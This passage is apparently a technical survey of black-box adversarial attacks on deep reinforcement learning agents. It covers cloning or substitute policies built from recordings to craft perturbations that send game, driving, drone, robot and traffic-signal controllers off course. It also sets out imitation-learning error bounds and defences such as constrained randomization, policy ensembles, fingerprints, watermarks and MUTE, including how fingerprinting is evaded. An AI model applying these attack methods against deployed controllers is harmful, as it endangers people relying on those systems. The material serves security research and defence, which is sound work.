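The method is weaker against agents that see images, because ν has to choose thousands of pixel values at once. For such agents, *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator network to produce harmful perturbations. A "shadow Q model" guides the generator by estimating the return the victim will earn from a perturbed image and an action. Despite its name, the shadow model does not predict what the victim will do. In a simulated running task, the attack reduced the victim's reward from 859 to 2, while white-box projected gradient descent with the same budget reduced it to 151. Training took 160,000 environment steps and 800,000 queries to the victim, after which the attack needed no more queries.

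In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Sun also trained an attack on the victim's responses and compared it with perturbations computed on substitute agents. In Pong, their attack reduced the victim's score from 20.62 to −12.07. Perturbations from the substitutes left the score at 19.5 or higher, although the same methods brought it to −11 or lower when they used the victim's own gradients. The substitutes worked much better in Breakout, where the best of them cut the score from 345.83 to 44.40, and Yu and Sun's attack cut it to 38.23.

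These results are stronger evidence about transfer between agents than about cloning, because Yu and Sun trained the substitutes on the game, not on the victim's actions. The gradient-sign attacks in Pong also had tiny perturbation budgets, at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yu and Sun's own attack had another advantage because it was trained using the victim's least preferred action at each step, which a log of actions doesn't show.

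### When a clone was worth training

A surrogate is most useful when the victim withstands noise and the attacker can't practice on the victim. On the physical robot, noise had no effect, while the surrogate attack sent the robot off the track in most drives. In DroneRun, noise at a budget of 0.10 caused violations equal to 43% of a full episode, more than the surrogate attack caused. The Atari results fit this pattern, since surrogates produced strong attacks on Inkawhich and colleagues' noise-trained victims but did no better than noise against Zhao and colleagues' more fragile ones. The pattern has exceptions, such as CarRun, where noise beat the surrogate attack at the smallest budget even though the task and victim were the same as at larger budgets.

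Even where a surrogate helps, it may not need to be a clone. The robot attack worked about as well with another agent's demonstrations, which suggests that much of what the attacker needs to know is about the task rather than the particular victim. Against a team, an attacker who can see all the observations may do as well without recording any actions. Only the multi-agent study tested an ordinary behavior clone, and it trained that clone on a short recording, so its results may understate what cloning can do.

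An attacker who can run the victim hundreds of thousands of times can train a perturbing policy directly against it and plan further ahead than a one-step gradient attack. An attacker who has only a simulator and recordings of the victim could train the policy against a clone instead, but none of these studies tried this. The policy might learn to exploit mistakes that only the clone makes, so the clone would have to be accurate even in the unusual situations that the attack creates.

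## How much data the surrogate needs

The surrogates in these studies learned from between 150 and five million recorded steps. Longer recordings did not reliably produce better attacks. The table compares eight studies. "Extra work in the task" covers any training or calculation that requires a simulator or a model of the task.

| Study | Recording | What each record holds | Extra work in the task | Fidelity | Attack result |
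|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir, Pong | Every step of the victim's training | Observation, action, reward, next observation | Training an agent to lose | Not reported | Victim kept losing |
| Behzadan and Hsu, CartPole | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | Observation, action, reward, next observation | 100,000 steps shown | Not reported | 3 to 175 changed actions per 500 steps (DQN victim) |
| Xiao and colleagues, five tasks | Not reported | Observations, Q-values | None | Not reported | More damage than new agents in TORCS |
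| Zhao and colleagues, three games | 500 episodes | Observations, actions | None | 86% to 97% | About as much damage as noise |
| Chen and colleagues, CartPole and Pong | Not reported for imitation | Observation, action | Training the copy, length not reported | Similar action probabilities in 97% of states (CartPole) | 41% of perturbations worked in Pong, perhaps without imitation |
| *Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* | 150 steps | Observation, action | Computing thousands of candidates | Largest action error 0.037 or 0.463 | Not tested |
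| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks*, cars and drones | 20 episodes (6,000 steps in most tasks) | Observation, action, next observation | 12,000 steps | Not reported | More violations than noise in 12 of 15 tests |
| Saleh and colleagues, traffic signal | 2 episodes, steps not reported | Queues and waits on one road, signal phase | None | 79% | Average wait rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds |

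Of these eight, only Behzadan and Hsu varied the length of the recording and measured the effect on the attack. They write that a defender would need a model of how a copy's accuracy depends on the number of observations, but leave that model to future work. The 2026 robot study also leaves the effect of dataset size to future work.

### Why the number of steps can mislead

Five hundred steps from one CartPole episode contain less information than 500 unrelated situations, because each reading is close to the one before it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that, for this reason, longer episodes do not necessarily lower a clone's error rate. Theorists therefore usually count recorded episodes instead of steps.

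Recordings of the same length can also give very different results. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* describes two agents in the CarRun driving task that the attack could barely harm when it used each agent's own 20 episodes. Swapping the recordings raised the average cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one agent and from 0.0 to 129.8 for the other. Only about one step in 2,000 was unsafe in this task, so chance in training the attacker's models may have mattered more than the amount of data.

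Practice in a simulator can make up for a short recording. The robot attack compares the recordings with the surrogate's own practice. The researchers also tried three simpler scores that used only the recordings to measure how unusual an observation was. At a budget of 0.10, the best of these produced 65%, 55% and 41% of the full method's cost in CarCircle, CarRun and DroneCircle, respectively. Even with the simpler scores, the surrogate policy had practiced in the simulator, so the comparison does not capture everything the simulator contributed.

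### How a clone's errors add up

The theory of imitation learning addresses a related question, which is how much worse a clone would do than the expert if it performed the task itself. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the clone's extra cost can grow with the square of T. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound as

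J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost, π̂ is the clone and π* is the expert. The clone has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about ε. That mistake may take it to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow, so it can keep making mistakes for up to T further steps.

In CartPole, suppose each step after the pole falls counts as a loss of 1. If a clone disagrees with the expert 1% of the time over 500 steps, the bound is 500² × 0.01 = 2,500. No policy can lose more than 500 steps, so this bound is uninformative. It falls below 500 only when the clone makes fewer than one mistake per 500 steps.

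The danger is real in tasks where a mistake is permanent. If the first wrong push in CartPole always toppled the pole at once, a clone with a 1% chance of error at each step would lose about 402 of the 500 steps on average. In practice, the next push can usually correct a wrong one.

Ross and colleagues reduce the problem with an interactive method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. After training a first clone on the expert's recordings, it repeats four steps:

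1. Run the current clone in the task.
2. Ask the expert what it would have done in each situation the clone reached.
3. Add those answers to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new clone on the whole collection.

The clone can then learn to recover from its own mistakes. The bound on its extra cost becomes uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the best error rate achievable on the situations collected during training. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If a wrong push loses at most two steps, a 1% error rate over 500 steps gives a bound of 2 × 500 × 0.01 = 10 steps, plus the constant. If the expert cannot repair the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

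An attacker needs query access to use DAgger, because the victim is the expert and has to respond to situations the surrogate reaches. A passive observer can't arrange this, but once the attack begins, the attacker can keep recording how the victim reacts to false observations and to the situations they cause. The replica in the 2017 Pong attack learned from altered observations this way.

### How many episodes the theory requires

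Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, relate a clone's loss to the number of recorded episodes, N. They consider a task with |S| possible states and H steps per episode, so H plays the same role as T above. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, the clone can copy that action exactly wherever the recordings cover it. It can go wrong only in states that the recordings missed, which the expert reaches with a probability of at most about |S|/N at each step. Using that as ε in the earlier bound limits the clone's expected loss to roughly

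min{H, |S|H²/N}

If we divide CartPole's readings into 1,000 states and want the clone to lose at most 50 of 500 steps, the formula gives five million episodes, ignoring constant factors. Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can do better on every task, even if it can query the expert during training. This doesn't contradict DAgger's better bound, because the hardest tasks include mistakes from which the expert cannot recover.

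An attacker with a simulator is in a better position. If the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state, the expected loss is at most about

min{H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N}

In the same example, 100,000 episodes would be enough. The method copies the expert wherever the recordings show what to do. Elsewhere, it uses the known dynamics to find a policy that visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does in a second set of recordings. This gives a theoretical reason why simulator access can replace recordings, although finding the best such policy can take an impractical amount of computation.

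These numbers are so large partly because the analysis treats every state as unrelated to every other and lets the expert follow a different rule at each step. A neural network normally uses one set of weights throughout the episode, so an example from step 20 also helps at step 400. Foster and colleagues analyze this case for behavior cloning with the usual cross-entropy loss. For an expert that doesn't randomize, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone's loss is at most

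8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded episodes, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the clone could represent. With a million possible policies, δ = 0.05, and R = 500, as in CartPole, about 1,400 episodes keep the loss below 50. The loss now grows in proportion to R instead of the square of the episode's length.

The proof is based on whole episodes instead of single steps. The clone and the expert take the same actions until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. The clone's loss is at most R times that chance. The effect of a 1% error rate can therefore depend heavily on how the errors are spread across episodes. If errors occur independently at each step, more than 99% of 500-step episodes contain at least one. If they all fall in 2% of episodes, and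 the clone is wrong on half the steps in those episodes, the average loss is at most 10 steps.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning trained agents in Walker2d (the simulated two-legged robot) and the Atari game BeamRider. Longer episodes did not make the clones do worse when rewards were scaled to make episodes of different lengths comparable.

The result assumes that the victim's policy is among those the surrogate can represent. Saleh and colleagues' one-road surrogate violates this assumption, because the controller's choice also depends on traffic that is not in the surrogate's input. Victims that randomize can also be much harder to copy. In the worst case, halving the clone's loss takes four times as many episodes, instead of twice as many. This might affect a PPO victim that samples its actions, but Saleh and colleagues' PPO controller always chose the most probable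 phase.

All of these bounds concern the reward a surrogate would lose if it performed the task, but an attacker only needs the surrogate to find harmful perturbations, and one that performs poorly can still do that. Behzadan and Hsu note that 100,000 training steps were too few for their surrogates to reach optimal play in CartPole, yet many of the resulting perturbations transferred. A small loss of reward also does not guarantee transfer, because the bounds cover behavior on true observations and the attacker will supply false ones.

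### When a perfect match gives the wrong direction

Suppose a victim observes four numbers, s = (1, 0.4, 0, 0), and pushes left whenever the weighted sum w·s is positive. Its weights are w = (0.2, 0.5, 3, 1), so the sum is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 and it pushes left. This sum is the victim's margin for pushing left, and the attacker wants to make it negative.

The third input is 0 in every recording, perhaps because it reports a fault that never occurred. The fourth is 0 at this moment but varies elsewhere in the recordings. An attacker can learn the first, second and fourth weights from the victim's behavior, at least well enough to predict its actions. The third weight never affects a recorded action, so a surrogate that differs from the victim only in that weight still matches every recorded action.

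To reverse the push, the gradient-sign method moves each input by ε = 0.1 in the direction that lowers the surrogate's sum. The table shows the effect on the real victim.

| Surrogate's third weight | Change to the third input | Victim's margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | −0.1 | −0.07 |
| 0 | None | 0.23 |
| −3 (sign reversed) | +0.1 | 0.53 |

With the correct surrogate, the attack lowers the margin by 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 3 + 1) = 0.47, so the victim pushes right. With the third sign reversed, the attack makes the victim prefer "left" more strongly than it did without the attack. Random noise would do better, because two of the 16 possible patterns of plus and minus 0.1 make the victim push right, so randomly chosen signs work one time in eight.

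The sign of the third weight is mostly random, because surrogates start with random weights and training on the recorded actions can't correct a weight whose input is always zero. Penalizing large weights would shrink it toward zero, but the gradient-sign method ignores a weight's size, so a weight of −0.001 harms the attack as much as a weight of −3.

Few real inputs stay constant, but a skilled player can make other inputs almost as hard to learn about. If two inputs always rise and fall together by the same amount, the recordings show only their combined effect. An attacker who perturbs them separately needs to know each one's effect, which a longer recording of the same kind of play won't reveal. A failed attack could reveal the missing sign if raising the third input leaves the push unchanged and lowering it reverses the push.

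A surrogate can also have low fidelity and still produce the right perturbation. A surrogate with weights (5, 0.1, 1, 1) would disagree with the victim on many observations, such as (1, −1, 0, 0). But all four weights have the correct sign, so its perturbation also lowers the victim's margin to −0.07. Saleh and colleagues found that 79% fidelity was enough for their traffic attack.

### Choosing among precomputed controllers

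*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* requires the copy's action to be within a tolerance ψ of the victim's in every possible state, which is stricter than requiring agreement on recorded observations. A short recording cannot establish this, so the attacker also uses knowledge of how the victim was trained, including its network architecture, its reward function and an approximate model of the system it controls.

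The offline phase uses no recordings of the victim. It relies on the fact that training by gradient ascent should stop where small changes to the weights no longer improve the expected return, J. The attacker tries to list every set of weights θ where this could happen:

1. Choose many sets of weights on a regular grid and estimate the return of each.
2. Increase each weight by a small amount c and divide the change in return by c, which gives an approximate gradient.
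3. Fit a smooth function to these gradients, so that it can estimate the gradient between grid points.
4. Use a constraint solver to find sets of weights where the estimated gradient is close enough to zero, keeping each new candidate at least a distance b from the earlier ones.

(The printed formula requires this distance from only one earlier candidate, but the method needs it from all of them.)

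What counts as "close enough" depends on a bound on the error in the estimated gradient. One term in that bound is 2m̄/c, where m̄ is the largest error in the estimated return. The experiments used c = 0.05, so an error of 0.01 in the return could add 0.4 to the error in the gradient. A less accurate model of the system therefore leaves more candidates to consider.

If the error bounds hold, at least one candidate's weights are within b of the victim's. The attacker sets b to at most ψ/G, where G is an upper bound on how fast the action changes with the weights. That candidate's action is then within ψ of the victim's in every state, but the attacker does not yet know which candidate it is.

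In the online phase, the attacker watches the victim and discards any candidate whose action differs from the victim's by more than ψ at any step. The researchers tested this on a pendulum and on mountain car, in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Both victims were neural networks trained with PPO. The online phase ran 25 times for each task, from different starting conditions and with 150 observations each time.

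| | Pendulum | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ψ | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Candidates before observation | 2,047 | 9,136 |
| Candidates with weights within b of the victim's | 5 | 7 |
| Average number left after 150 observations | 4.24 | 6.13 |
| Range over 25 runs | 1 to 13 | 2 to 23 |
| Largest action error of the best candidate in one run | 0.037 | 0.463 |

The attacker needs so few steps because they only have to distinguish between policies the attacker has already computed. But the tolerance for mountain car is loose. In the standard version of the task, the action ranges from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.55 is more than a quarter of the full range. The pendulum's torque ranges from −2 to 2, so its tolerance is only 1% of the full range.

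One mountain-car run had the same problem as the four-number example. Three candidates stayed within the tolerance on the recorded trajectory. When the researchers sampled states from the whole state space, one of the three exceeded the tolerance in states that the trajectory had missed. An attacker with only that recording could not have told that this candidate was wrong.

The offline phase also looks practical only for very small networks. The pendulum's controller had 11 parameters, and a grid with ten values for each would contain 100 billion points. Chen and colleagues' default CartPole networks have more than 4,000 parameters.

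The paper does not test any perturbations, but meeting its goal would imply that they transfer from the candidate to the victim, whereas high average fidelity would not. If the candidate's action is within ψ of the victim's both before and after a perturbation, the changes in their actions can differ by at most 2ψ. For the pendulum, any perturbation that raises the right candidate's torque by more than 0.08 must therefore raise the victim's torque too. An attacker who can't tell which remaining candidate is right could look for a perturbation that raises the torque of all of them by more than 0.08. In mountain car, the required change is 1.1, more than half the full range of actions, and there may be no small perturbation that produces it.

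## Making a policy harder to copy

A victim that always takes its best action gives an observer a correct label at every step. In their study of CartPole agents, Behzadan and Hsu proposed constrained randomization, in which the victim sometimes takes a slightly worse action. This would make the recordings less reliable while reducing the victim's return only a little.

### Choosing at random among good actions

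The victim limits the loss it will accept at each decision. An action's loss is how far its Q-value falls below the best action's. Suppose a Pong agent has the Q-values below and the limit is 0.05.

| Action | Q-value | Loss | Eligible under the rule in the text | Eligible under the printed algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.50 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Stay still | 0.47 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
| Down | 0.10 | 0.40 | No | Yes |

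In the text, the agent chooses among actions whose loss is below the limit. It would move up half the time and stay still half the time, at an average loss of 0.015. The printed algorithm has the inequality backwards and allows actions whose loss is at or above the limit, so the agent would choose between up and down, at an average loss of 0.20. In CartPole, the printed rule would make the agent push in a random direction just when the wrong push is most likely to drop the pole.

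Behzadan and Hsu did not test the defense. Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, corrected the inequality and ran experiments. In their version, the victim takes its preferred action with probability δ. Otherwise it picks at random among the other actions whose loss is below a limit ρ, if there are any. They bound the expected loss over N steps by

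N(1 − δ)ρ

With δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.05, an agent would lose at most 3 points over a 200-step episode. This bound assumes accurate Q-values, and Piazza and Behzadan caution that the actual loss can differ from the expected loss.

### Imitators learned more slowly

Piazza and Behzadan trained imitators on recordings of randomized DQN agents in Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders, using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations as in the 2019 attack. Early in training, these imitators generally scored lower than a control imitator, so the defense slowed their learning. It is less clear that it left them with a worse final policy, since they also learned from their own practice.

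Deviating from its top-ranked action hurt the victim's performance much more in some games than in others. In one CartPole setting, the victim chose its second-ranked push in 1,345 of 2,000 steps and still kept the pole up for the full 200 steps in all ten episodes. (The paper lists this setting as δ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.01, but the counts make sense only if the two values are swapped.) In Breakout, a victim that tried to deviate at every step, with ρ = 0.1, lasted about 850 steps per game, compared with about 5,200 for one that tried half the time, with ρ = 0.02.

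The CartPole defense had hardly any randomness, so it may not protect the policy, even though it appears to do so without reducing performance. With δ near zero and only two actions, the victim almost always takes the second-best push when the loss is small and the best push otherwise. A behavior clone could learn this fixed rule like any other.

When δ is 0.7, an observer can still find the unpredictable victim's preferred action by taking the most common one in similar situations. Piazza and Behzadan calculate that seeing the preferred action t times takes t/δ observations on average, so 1,000 sightings would take about 1,430 steps. They also give a far more pessimistic estimate, which assumes the imitator must observe every possible sequence of good and bad choices separately. A neural network doesn't need to see every sequence, because it generalizes from one situation to another.

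Randomization could even help an attacker compute perturbations. If the victim randomizes only when it loses little by doing so, an attacker can see from its varied actions which decisions are close. Ordinary recordings don't identify these decisions, and they are the ones a small perturbation can most easily change. This is a guess, because Piazza and Behzadan measured the imitators' scores but did not test whether perturbations transferred. They also did not try an imitator designed with the defense in mind.

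### How much randomness can hide

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, studied how an agent can reach a goal while revealing as little as possible about its policy. Their observer watches the agent move between states and estimates the probability of each move. They define the information that one observed move reveals as

1 / Σ p(1 − p)

where the sum covers the possible next states and p is the probability of each. If there are two equally likely moves, the information is 2. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, it is about 5.6. If the agent always makes the same move, the information is infinite, because a single observation settles the matter.

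An observer can soon estimate even a fifty-fifty choice, the best case for the agent, because the standard error is only five percentage points after 100 independent observations. The total information also depends on how many moves the observer sees, so randomness that lengthens the agent's route can make the policy easier to copy. On an 11 by 11 grid, Karabag and colleagues compared their method with policies designed to make the agent's path as unpredictable as possible. When those policies allowed an average of 60 or 120 steps, the agent passed through the observed squares so often that the observer learned the policies' probabilities.

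An agent can also stay out of sight, though this helped little in another of their examples. Going through areas that the observer couldn't see reduced the average number of observed moves only from 82 to 79, because the agent had to cross observed ground to reach those areas.

### Switching between policies

Karabag and colleagues assume that the agent uses the same probabilities throughout. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, instead trained a set of policies and had the agent pick one at random for each episode. The observer sees the states and actions but not which policy is running, so a behavior clone learns their average:

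π̂(a | s) = Σᵢ p(i | s) πᵢ(a | s)

Here p(i | s) is the probability that policy i is running, given that the agent is in state s. Suppose two neighboring squares, A and B, both lead to the goal. One policy always goes from A to B and then to the goal, and the other from B to A and then to the goal. Each needs at most two moves, but a clone that mixes them may go back and forth between A and B several times before reaching the goal.

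Zhan and colleagues train the policies to combine badly in this way by maximizing the ensemble's expected return minus β times the clone's expected return, where β sets how much performance the owner will give up to lower the clone's return. No clone exists during training, so they simulate one by drawing a new policy at every step instead of once per episode.

The experiments used pairs of policies on a 10 by 10 grid, where the agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches the goal in a corner. The clones learned from a million recorded steps.

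| Agent | Its average return | Its clone's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial ensemble | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary ensemble with a similar return | −16.74 | −16.67 |
| Optimal policy | −9 | Not reported |

The clone of the adversarial ensemble took nearly three times as long as the ensemble to reach the goal. The ordinary ensemble's clone did as well as the original, so switching between two imperfect policies was not enough to protect against copying. However, the protection made the agent slower, as the adversarial ensemble took 80% longer than an optimal policy.

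An observer that remembers earlier moves can defeat the defense by working out which policy is running. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues trained ensembles against such an observer, which used a recurrent network. The ensembles played either optimally or very badly, and in both cases the clone did about as well as the ensemble. Such an observer is realistic, because the surrogate of Zhao and colleagues already takes past observations and actions as input. Zhan and colleagues also leave out imitators that practice in the environment, which would include the attacks built on GAIL or Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations.

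A low return for the clone is also weak evidence of protection against perturbations. At each square, the clone gives the best prediction possible from the current state alone. It plays badly because it combines moves from different plans, but an attacker needs the surrogate only to compute perturbations. The clone's averaged policy might still give poor gradients if the policies in the ensemble respond differently to a false observation, but the grid experiments don't test this.

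### Detecting the observer or hiding the algorithm

Chen and colleagues suggest three defenses against their extraction attack, all untested. An owner could look for unusual patterns of use, add randomness to the agent's behavior, or train the agent with a secret algorithm.

Copying looks difficult to detect. In the same paper, Chen and colleagues explain that their attacker runs the victim in its normal environment, so the inputs look like ordinary use. An attacker who only records the agent at work sends it no inputs. Detection is more promising against an attacker who has to make up observations. The countermeasure in *Stealthy Imitation* alters the policy's outputs when an input falls outside the valid range, but recordings of normal operation would not trigger it.

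Adding randomness might cause the classifier to misidentify the victim's training algorithm, but Chen and colleagues expect that it would also make the agent less useful, as in constrained randomization.

The classifier can only choose among algorithms it has seen, so it couldn't identify a secret one. Keeping the algorithm secret could noticeably weaken that attack, since perturbations in the Pong test transferred much better between agents trained with the same algorithm. Secrecy would help less against behavior cloning, which doesn't require the attacker to know the algorithm. The owner would also have to invent a training method that works as well as the known ones but is unlike them.

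Some policies may be hard to copy even if they have no defense. Tekgul and Asokan tried to reproduce the extraction attack while working on *FLARE*, their method for fingerprinting agents, and could not obtain good copies. They suggest that Chen and colleagues may have succeeded because they chose simpler tasks.

### Recognizing a copy

A fingerprint is an existing feature of the victim that its owner can look for in a suspected copy. In FLARE, the fingerprint is a set of ten masks, which are fixed patterns that each change the victim's action when added to almost any observation. Tekgul and Asokan find each mask by raising the victim's loss while keeping the loss low for five other agents trained separately on the same game. The mask therefore exploits a weakness that the other agents mostly don't share.

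A neutral judge lets the suspect play and adds one mask for 40 steps in each test episode. If the suspect takes the same action as the victim in at least half of those steps, the mask counts as a vote for "stolen". The majority of the ten votes decides the verdict. In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, this test identified exact copies and never flagged an independently trained agent. It also identified Pong agents that a thief had trained for another 200 episodes, with average agreement between 88% and 94%.

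A thief who knows about fingerprints can evade detection. Tekgul and Asokan retrained a stolen Pong agent to resist adversarial perturbations. Its agreement with the original agent fell to 4%, it received no votes, and its score did not drop. If the owner had already trained the original in the same way, the fingerprint survived this attack in Pong, with agreement of at least 84%.

These tests all concern a thief who takes the network itself. Tekgul and Asokan leave copies made by imitation for future work. If imitation preserved the fingerprint, it would also put the owner at risk, because the copy would share a weakness that an attacker could use against the victim. An agent trained from scratch would probably not reveal that weakness.

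Owners add watermarks deliberately, unlike fingerprints. Chen and colleagues' copies lost one watermark, but newer ones survive copying better. With *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)*, the extraction rate on unfamiliar tasks after copying was 27.59% on one benchmark and 37.29% on another, roughly three and five times an older watermark's rates. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) describes a watermark that doesn't lower the robot's performance and that an owner can detect from physical measurements made at a distance.

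All these methods can identify a copy only if someone uses it where the owner can examine it. They may deter a company from selling a stolen policy. But an attacker who wants to mislead the victim can keep the surrogate on a private computer and send only the perturbations it produces. The victim then receives false observations, and the owner has no copy to test.

### Recordings that mislead a learner

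An owner can also alter the recordings instead of the policy. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) does this for robot demonstrations that an owner wants to publish for evaluating policies but not for training them. The method, MUTE, encodes the robot's current and future actions in a faint pattern added to each camera image. A policy trained on these images learns to read the pattern, which is easier than learning to interpret the scene, and so it fails on images without the pattern.

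No pixel changes by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The table gives the success rates of SmolVLA, a policy that acts on images and written instructions, after training on different versions of the recordings. All tests used clean images.

| Task set | Unaltered recordings | Random noise | MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 74.2% | 56.3% | 7.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 74.4% | 54.9% | 0.0% |
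| LIBERO-Goal | 85.4% | 75.3% | 0.4% |
| Meta-World | 62.6% | 63.6% | 33.4% |
| RoboTwin | 78.4% | 72.5% | 17.0% |

Policies trained on MUTE's altered images looked successful during training, but after 10,000 training steps their prediction error was 0.031 on altered images and 0.785 on clean ones. On a physical two-armed robot, policies trained on unaltered recordings succeeded in 90% of cup handovers and 60% of dish-washing trials, while those trained on altered recordings never succeeded. The original policy's return doesn't fall, because its own inputs don't change. The altered recordings can also still be used to evaluate an existing policy, whose measured error changed by at most 2% in the five task sets above.

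The researchers also tried removing the pattern before training. On LIBERO-Spatial, reducing the images to 3 bits of color depth raised success from 7.0% to 30.4%, and converting them to grayscale raised it to 23.4%. A version of MUTE that uses only brightness kept success at 0.0% after grayscale conversion. The researchers assumed that the person training the policy has no other demonstrations, so the tests don't show how much a few clean recordings would help.

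MUTE should hinder an attacker who trains a surrogate on published recordings, though the researchers did not test perturbation attacks. It can't protect a robot from someone who records its camera feed directly. The pattern encodes a window of 50 actions, most of which the robot has not yet taken when the camera captures the image, so the owner can add it only after the robot has taken them. An attacker who plans to alter the robot's observations already needs access to that feed, and can record images from it without the pattern.
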